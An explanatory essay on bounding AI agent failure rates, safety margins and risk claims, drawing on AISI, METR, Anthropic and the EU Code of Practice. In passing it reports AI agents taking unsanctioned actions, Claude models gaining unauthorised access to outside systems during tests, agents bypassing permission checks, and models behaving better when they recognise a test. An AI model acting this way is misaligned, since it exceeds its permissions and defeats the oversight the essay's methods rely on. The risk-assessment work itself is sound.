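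Counting only complete successes can hide steady progress. Suppose a break-in takes 50 steps and any mistake ends the attempt. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time succeeds about once in 200 attempts, and would probably score zero out of 12. At 99% per step, it succeeds 61% of the time. An evaluator who records how far each attempt gets has a better chance of anticipating this jump.

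A failure rate averaged over several models can be a poor guide to any one of them, because a single model may account for most of the failures. AISI catalogued 19 unsanctioned actions by AI agents, and 17 of them came from one model, Anthropic's Mythos 5.

If the agent service changed models 50,000 tasks ago and its operator can't justify using the earlier record, the bound rises from 150 incidents to 600. The operator can look for smaller changes by comparing periods in the log. If ten minor incidents occurred independently and at a constant rate, there would be only about a 1% chance that nine or more fell in the second half of the tasks. The same test can't detect a change in the serious failure rate when the log contains no serious incidents.

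Attackers' models can change even if the operator's own system doesn't. Engadget reports that after the AISI result, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as outdated. Forecasts also need to allow for sudden change, since METR's bootstrap for time horizons excludes sudden breaks in the trend. If an assessor assigns a 5% chance to a break large enough to exceed the forecast's upper limit, the total chance of exceeding it rises from 2.5% to about 7.4%.

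### Differences between tests and use

Even if the system stays the same, a single failure rate can mislead when conditions vary. *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic* (Popov, 2025) illustrates this with an invented fleet that drives in five kinds of road conditions. The assessor initially expects 10% of miles to be in the most dangerous conditions, where the average chance of an accident is 0.66% per mile. The fleet then drives 500 miles without an accident, including 127 in those conditions.

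The accident-free miles lower the estimated accident rate in every condition. But they also suggest that the dangerous conditions are more common than the assessor thought, raising their expected share to about 23%. On Popov's figures, the overall expected rate rises from about 2.3 to 2.5 accidents per 1,000 miles. An assessor who treated all miles alike would have concluded that the fleet was safer than expected.

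Popov's method requires a prior for each condition and for how often it occurs. If the log contains no failures, the operator of the agent service can get an upper bound without those priors. For each kind of task, the operator divides the number planned for next year by the number in the log. The operator then multiplies the largest of these ratios by three. The bound holds no matter how the failure rates differ between kinds of task, as long as the tasks are independent and each kind has a constant rate.

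Suppose the log contains 198,000 ordinary tasks and 2,000 payments, and next year's plan is for 9 million ordinary tasks and 1 million payments. The plan has about 45 times as many ordinary tasks as the log and 500 times as many payments. The larger ratio determines the bound, which is 1,500 incidents, ten times the original figure. For a kind of task that never appeared in the log, the clean record provides no bound. The operator can lower the 1,500 by testing more payments, or by limiting how many the agent makes until it has a longer record.

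Differences between a test and real use can also make an estimate too high or too low. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several reasons why Zero Energy may have been easier than a real attack. No security team was defending the network, some Windows protections were off, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards. But better tools, a larger budget or human guidance might have made the models more effective. An assessor who lowers the success rate for the first group of differences should also consider the second.

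A model that recognises a test may behave better during the test than in real use, and more tests of the same kind would not reveal the difference.

### The chance that the argument is flawed

An assessor can check each assumption and still overlook an error in the argument. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability of disaster is really the probability *if the argument behind it is sound*. The overall probability is

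P(harm) = P(harm if sound) × P(sound) + P(harm if flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose the operator calculates a 1 in 10 million chance that the agent will delete every customer's data next year, because two separate safety checks would have to fail at once. A reviewer thinks there is a 1% chance that this argument is flawed, perhaps because the checks have a common weakness that nobody noticed. If it is flawed, the reviewer puts the chance of the disaster at 1%. The overall probability is then

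0.0000001 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0001

or about 1 in 10,000, a thousand times the operator's figure. The second term accounts for 99.9% of it, so, as with the expected failure rate, reducing the doubt helps far more than improving the favourable case.

A 1% chance of a flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all journals received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted. Ord and colleagues also cite a sample of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* in which about 11% of statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding and transcription.

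"Probing the Improbable" divides an argument's possible flaws into those in its theory, its model and its calculation. For the agent service, the theory might be that past performance is a guide to the future, and the model might be that incidents are independent and occur at a constant rate. An operator that is 99% sure of its theory, 90% sure of its model given that theory, and 98% sure of its calculation is about 87% sure of the whole argument.

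In 1954, American scientists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15. They understood the physics, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7 that produced most of the energy. Using the highest plausible value for each quantity in the model would not have added the missing reaction. Ord and colleagues conclude that, besides using conservative inputs, an estimate has to withstand errors in the argument itself.

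When the calculated probability of a disaster is extremely low, doubt about the argument raises the estimate, because almost any alternative is higher. Ord and colleagues accept that, in general, a flawed argument could just as easily overstate the risk. Doubt matters much less when the calculated probability is 10%. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) describes a physicist who spoke of disaster probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a particle accelerator. We can learn very little about the overall risk from such a figure, because the chance of a mistake somewhere in the reasoning is vastly larger.

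A second, independent argument can reduce the risk from a flaw in the first. Suppose the operator also keeps offline backups that the agent can't reach. If each argument has a 1% chance of a flaw and the flaws are unrelated, the chance that both fail is 1 in 10,000. But if a tenth of the flaws in the first argument also undermine the second, the chance is about 1 in 1,000. The backups therefore need different software and different people to check them, as far as possible.

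### When nobody can estimate the second term

The chance of harm if the argument is flawed is usually the hardest number to estimate. An assessor can start with a range. If the chance of a flaw is between 0.1% and 10%, and the chance of harm given a flaw is also between 0.1% and 10%, the chance of both is between 1 in a million and 1 in 100. This range is wide, but it may be enough if even its upper end is acceptable.

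The assessor can also work backwards from an acceptable level of risk. Ord and colleagues did this for the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that some people feared could destroy the Earth. For illustration, they set the limit at 1,000 expected deaths and the chance of a flaw in the safety argument at 1 in 10,000. The chance of disaster given a flaw would then have to be below 0.15%, and they said they would need a substantive argument before accepting a figure that low. For the agent service, if the limit on the chance of harm is 1 in 100,000 and the chance of a flaw is 1%, someone has to defend the claim that the chance of harm given a flaw is below 1 in 1,000.

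If specific assumptions are in doubt, the assessor can calculate the result under several models. The table shows the results for the agent service, with one assumption changed at a time.

| Assumption | Upper bound on expected incidents next year |
|---|---|
| All the original assumptions hold | 150 |
| Only the 50,000 tasks since a model change count | 600 |
| Incidents cluster by customer, beta-binomial model | 650 |
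| Payments rise from 2,000 to 1 million | 1,500 |
| Incidents cluster by customer, equal clusters | 1,600 |

Raising the confidence level under the original assumptions would not cover these cases. Even at 99.99% confidence, the rule of three gives an upper bound of only about 460 incidents. If two assumptions fail together, the true bound could be higher than any in the table.

Some of these alternatives will be more plausible than others, but averaging them requires a probability for each, which may be another guess. Salako and Zhao recommend a method from the statistician David Draper of using a broader model that includes the doubtful assumption as a special case. Their own model treats independence this way. A broader model can show how much a conclusion depends on the assumption, but it can't cover a kind of failure that nobody thought to include.

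Sometimes the assessor should not give an overall probability, as in the trajectory framework when the range is too wide. I think this is right when the range includes both acceptable and unacceptable risks and no available evidence can narrow it. The assessor can still give the probability that holds if the argument is sound, list the ways the argument could fail, and state which tests would help. Decision-makers should not treat the missing probability as zero. If they would reject the plan were the risk at the top of the range, they can reduce the possible harm without first agreeing on how likely it is, for instance by limiting what the agent can delete.

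## Setting the margin and stating the claim

The operator of the agent service now has upper bounds for next year that range from 150 incidents to 1,600, depending on which assumption it doubts. To decide whether to run 10 million tasks, it needs one design value and a limit to compare it with. It should work in this order:

1. Fix the acceptable level of harm.
2. Choose the kind of design value, such as a mean or a 95% upper bound.
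3. List the allowances for known gaps in the evidence, each of them once.
4. Combine them.
5. Compare the result with the acceptable level.
6. Decide how many tasks to run, and on what conditions.
7. Name the events that would void the estimate.

The limit comes first because an operator that has already seen the estimate can usually find a reason to set the limit just above it. Changing limits also makes successive assessments hard to compare. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. Anyone comparing its assessments of those threats with the February report's has to check whether the threshold changed as well as the risk.

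### From 150 incidents to 3,270

Suppose an incident is the agent deleting customer data without being asked, and the operator's support team can repair the damage from 200 incidents a year. The acceptable level is then 200 expected incidents a year, or 20 per million tasks if the agent runs all 10 million. The operator chooses a 95% upper bound as its design value because an incident it can't repair costs far more than an idle engineer.

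The evidence has two known gaps. Monitoring catches only about half of the incidents, and tasks from the same customer tend to go wrong together. The table applies the allowances in turn, using the earlier figures of 100 tasks per customer and a correlation of 0.1.

| Step | Factor | Upper bound on the failure rate | Tasks per expected incident | Expected incidents in 10 million tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
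| Clean log of 200,000 tasks | | 1.5 in 100,000 | 66,700 | 150 |
| Half of incidents detected | 2 | 3 in 100,000 | 33,300 | 300 |
| Clustering by customer | 10.9 | 3.3 in 10,000 | 3,060 | 3,270 |

An operator that used only the first row would approve the plan, because 150 is below the limit of 200. With both allowances, the bound is 16 times that limit.

The last row implies one expected incident for every 3,060 further tasks. That rate is possible even though the agent has already completed 65 times that many tasks without a recorded incident. If the 65 incidents implied by this rate came in groups of about 11, they would have affected only six customers. If half of those customers never reported anything, the operator would expect to hear from three, and there is a 5% chance that it would hear from none.

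The bound of 3,270 may therefore be prudent or excessive, depending on how the operator misses incidents. If detection relies on complaints, a customer who doesn't report one incident may not report any, in which case multiplying the two factors is right. If detection relies on a log monitor that misses individual incidents at random, the monitor would miss all 11 of one customer's incidents only about once in 2,000 times, so the detection allowance adds almost nothing and the bound is about 1,600. The correlation of 0.1 may also be too high. The operator's minor incidents suggested a clustering factor of 4, which would give a bound of 1,200 if some customers report nothing and about 640 if the monitor misses incidents at random.

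All of these figures are well above 200, so the operator doesn't need to settle the argument to reject the plan for 10 million tasks. The figure of 3,270 is probably much too high as a forecast, but it is a reasonable limit on the next commitment, provided the operator replaces it as soon as better data is available.

Listing each allowance once matters most when several people handle the same number. If an engineer doubles the bound for missed incidents and a manager doubles it again "in case we missed some", they have allowed for the same missed incidents twice. An operator that is unsure about an allowance should give it a distribution and choose a quantile only for the final result, for the reasons given earlier about stacking.

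### The first stage

At the combined bound, the operator could run about 612,000 tasks before the expected number of incidents reached 200. Running that many would leave no room for anything missing from its list, such as a shared software failure or a flaw in the argument. If the operator reserves half of the limit for these and approves 300,000 tasks in the first quarter, the design value is 98 incidents and the remaining 102 are the safety margin. No formula determines how much to reserve, so the operator should record the choice of one-half as a judgement.

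The operator's choice of customers for this stage greatly affects how much the operator learns. The table shows the bound for 10 million tasks after a first stage without a recorded incident.

| First stage | Share of incidents detected | Upper bound for 10 million tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 3,270 |
| None | 90% | 1,820 |
| 300,000 tasks from the same 2,000 customers | 50% | 3,110 |
| 300,000 tasks from 30,000 new customers | 50% | 340 |
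| 300,000 tasks from 30,000 new customers | 90% | 189 |

If one customer's outcomes are strongly related, the operator learns little from 150 more clean tasks from that customer and far more from ten tasks each from many new customers. Together with better detection, the new customers' tasks bring the bound below 200. The operator could then approve at most about 5.3 million of the 10 million tasks while keeping half of the limit in reserve.

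These gains hold only if the new customers use the agent for the same kinds of work as regular customers, because people trying it for the first time may trust it with less important data. The 90% figure also has to apply to the original 200,000 tasks, which means searching the old logs again with the better monitor.

Checking again can reveal incidents that a first search missed. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests that a misconfiguration had left connected to the internet. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. The search had missed a set of transcripts from other runs with internet access, which contained a fourth. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million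 that the first stage flagged, and found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

The wider scan caught all four known incidents. If we treat them as four independent tests of the scan, the 95% lower bound on the share of incidents it detects is only 47%. Even 47% is generous, because all four incidents occurred in tests built by the same partner and resembled one another. Even a very large search can provide little evidence about its own detection rate unless someone plants incidents for it to find.

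### Events that void the estimate

The operator should stop relying on its estimate for the first quarter if:

- it changes the agent's model, tools or permissions;
- it confirms a serious incident;
- its monitoring catches fewer than half of the planted incidents;
- customers give the agent a riskier mix of tasks than before;
- it finds that a safeguard was not working.

The last of these can go unnoticed for a long time. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that filters meant to stop models from helping anyone build a biological weapon had an eleven-month gap, which ended in April 2026. Any estimate that assumed the filters covered those chats was invalid during that time, and nobody relying on it would have known. An operator therefore needs to test each safeguard on a schedule, as well as promise to react if one fails.

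The same steps apply to a forecast date. The operator's cautious estimate was 6.5 months until agents reach a 40-hour time horizon. If stronger safeguards take five months to build, the operator has a margin of about six weeks in which to start. Evidence of faster growth, such as METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, would invalidate that date.

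### What the EU Code of Practice asks for

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires developers of the most advanced models to take some of the same steps. Its safety chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, covers *systemic risks*, large-scale harms specific to such models. Companies that sign the code make commitments on four points about estimates.

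Under Measure 1.1, developers estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached. The estimate may be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and they must justify it and state its assumptions and uncertainties. Measure 3.4 requires an estimate of the probability and severity of each harm, but a word such as "moderate" is enough. Under Measure 4.1, they decide whether the risk is acceptable "incorporating a safety margin", which must account for uncertainty about the sources of the risk, its assessment and the safeguards against it.

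| Uncertainty the margin has to cover | The Code's examples | Equivalent for the agent service |
|---|---|---|
| Sources of the risk | Capabilities that improve after the assessment | A more capable model during the quarter |
| The assessment | Tests that fail to draw out a model's full abilities; the accuracy of similar assessments in the past | Missed incidents, clustering, and the operator's record of earlier bounds |
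| The safeguards | People or models circumventing, disabling or subverting them | A permission check that the agent bypasses |

The operator's two numerical allowances belong in the second row. Its reserve of 102 incidents would have to cover the first and third rows and any flaw in the argument, so the operator has good reason not to use it up.

Measure 7.2 requires each company to give the EU's AI Office a detailed justification for accepting the risk, including the margins and the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. Those conditions are close to the operator's list of voiding events. But the Code sets no quantile or confidence level. It requires only that the margin be "appropriate for the systemic risk", so one company could plan for the median and another for the 99th percentile, and both could claim to comply.

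Signing the Code is voluntary and is one way to comply with the AI Act's binding rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk. A company that doesn't sign has to show that it complies by other means. Under the Act as originally passed, those rules applied from August 2025 and the European Commission could enforce them from August 2026. The 2026 amendment that postponed the rules for high-risk systems concerned a separate part of the Act. The experts who drafted the Code's safety chapter assumed that it would cover only about 5 to 15 companies. The chapter would not cover an agent service that rents its model from one of them.

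### Margins in developers' frameworks

Developers describe their own rules for dangerous capabilities in safety frameworks. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template for these frameworks, based mainly on the EU Code, though METR does not present it as a recommendation. Its summary states that "safety margins are applied based on uncertainty levels" but does not specify how large the margin should be for a given level of uncertainty.

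The template contains enough detail to work out a margin. One risk tier begins when a model has a 50% chance of solving hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. The developer fully reassesses its most capable model at least every six months, with some exceptions. If the length of the challenges that models can solve grew at the rates estimated earlier for time horizons, it would increase by a factor of 2.6 in six months at the central rate and 3.5 at the 95th percentile. A developer that wanted a 95% chance of not crossing the tier unnoticed would have to act when a model reached about 2.3 hours. More frequent checks would allow a smaller margin, and the template includes lighter tests each time a model's effective training compute doubles.

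Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy relies more on argument. The blogger thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes the policy's design principle as flexibility and a "strong argument", with a risk report every three to six months. The August report also states its key conclusions in words. For example, Anthropic concludes that severe, pervasive and unknown misalignment is "very unlikely" in the models the report covers. It supports this with four more specific claims, two that such misalignment is "unlikely" and two that it is "somewhat unlikely". Several moderate arguments can justify a strong conclusion if they are independent, but a reader can't check the combination without knowing what probabilities the words stand for and how likely the arguments are to fail together.

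A margin also does little if exceeding it has no consequences. Companies that sign the EU Code agree to proceed only if they find the risk acceptable. By contrast, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi reports a complaint by Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, that the third version of its policy abandoned the company's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when it can't provide enough assurance. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Flexibility helps when a threshold turns out to be badly drawn, but it also lets a company move the limit after seeing the estimate.

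### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In its August report, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low in February. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is an outside review of whether Anthropic's evidence supported that rating. METR's best guess was that the risk was low, but the reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

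Their agreement rested mainly on the models' limited capabilities, rather than on the safeguards or alignment training. If a model is safe mainly because it can't do much damage, the rating no longer applies once a more capable model arrives, even if the report is recent.

The review was fairly lightweight. Jurkovic and colleagues relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to redact their review or veto its publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change any conclusions. The internal version contained examples missing from the public one, which led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public report would therefore have needed a larger allowance for missed incidents, but couldn't have known that.

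METR had found a similar gap between evidence and conclusion in the February report. Anthropic claimed a very low risk of catastrophe from models automating research, based partly on a staff survey. METR (2026) criticised the survey's small sample and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but it agreed because of evidence that appeared later, including its own tests of the model.

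METR had much more access for the August report's section on automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Both can be true, because an early warning threshold is supposed to sit well below the level of serious danger. But if the models had crossed it, Anthropic had already used up some of the time the warning was meant to provide.

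In these reviews, METR accepted conclusions that it thought the published evidence didn't establish. A risk report should therefore state separately how high the risk probably is and how high it could be without contradicting the evidence. Evidence that makes a low risk probable may not rule out a much higher one.

### Checking earlier bounds

The EU Code refers to the accuracy of similar assessments, which gives operators another reason to compare their past bounds with what happened. For the agent service, the operator would count breaches, meaning months in which the number of minor incidents exceeded the forecast's upper limit.

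A short record without breaches is weak evidence. The table shows how often a series of forecasts would have no breaches, if the forecasts are independent.

| True coverage of the limits | No breach in 5 forecasts | No breach in 10 | No breach in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 80% | 33% | 11% | 1% |
| 60% | 8% | 0.6% | 0.004% |

An operator whose "95%" limits hold only 80% of the time still has about a one-in-three chance of seeing no breaches in five forecasts, though only about a 1% chance in 20. A single breach is also weak evidence. One breach in five forecasts is about twice as likely at 80% coverage as at 95%, while two breaches are nearly ten times as likely.

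The record is useful only if the operator writes down each limit before the data arrive and keeps the failures in the record. The operator should also note the size of each breach, since a count of 31 against a limit of 30 calls for a smaller correction than a count of 300. If several forecasts are breached for the same reason, such as a bad update that affects every kind of incident in the same month, those breaches count as roughly one failure.

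Limits that are never exceeded can also be far too high. If the limit is 500 every month and the count never exceeds 20, the operator is probably wasting money. It can detect this by checking where the counts fall within the whole forecast distribution, as with the disengagement forecasts in an earlier section. Good coverage for minor incidents doesn't guarantee good coverage for serious ones, but if counts of common events regularly exceed their limits, the operator has little reason to trust the same method for rare events.

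### Wording the claim

A claim should contain enough detail for someone else to find out later that it was wrong. For the first stage, the operator of the agent service could write:

> Our agent will run at most 300,000 tasks between 1 January and 31 March 2027. The 95% upper confidence bound on the rate at which it deletes customer data without being asked is 3.27 per 10,000 tasks, or about 98 expected incidents in 300,000 tasks. The actual number could be higher by chance. The bound is based on 200,000 tasks for 2,000 customers, in which we recorded no incidents. It assumes that we detect at least half of these incidents, that outcomes for the same customer have a correlation of at most 0.1, that different customers' incidents are independent, and that the agent and its mix of tasks stay the same. The claim expires on 31 March 2027, or earlier if we change the agent's model, tools or permissions,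 confirm an incident, or find that a safeguard or our monitoring has failed.

Few customers would enjoy reading that, and the operator may prefer something shorter:

> Our agent has safely completed 200,000 tasks, and the latest version is even safer than the last. We are 95% confident that serious incidents are extremely unlikely.

The second statement is close to useless. "Safely" may mean only that nobody complained, and "serious incidents" could be anything from a lost file to a stolen database. "Extremely unlikely" doesn't specify the exposure, such as the number of tasks. An incident with a 1 in a million chance per task sounds extremely unlikely, but 10 are expected in 10 million tasks. The 95% doesn't refer to any bound.

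The comparison with the last version is no better. Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, quotes Anthropic as explaining that a model called safer than its predecessor is one that "scored better on a set of evals someone built". Such a claim should at least name the tests and give the statistical uncertainty in the difference in scores. The short statement also has no expiry date, so the operator could leave it on its website after replacing the model that completed the 200,000 tasks.
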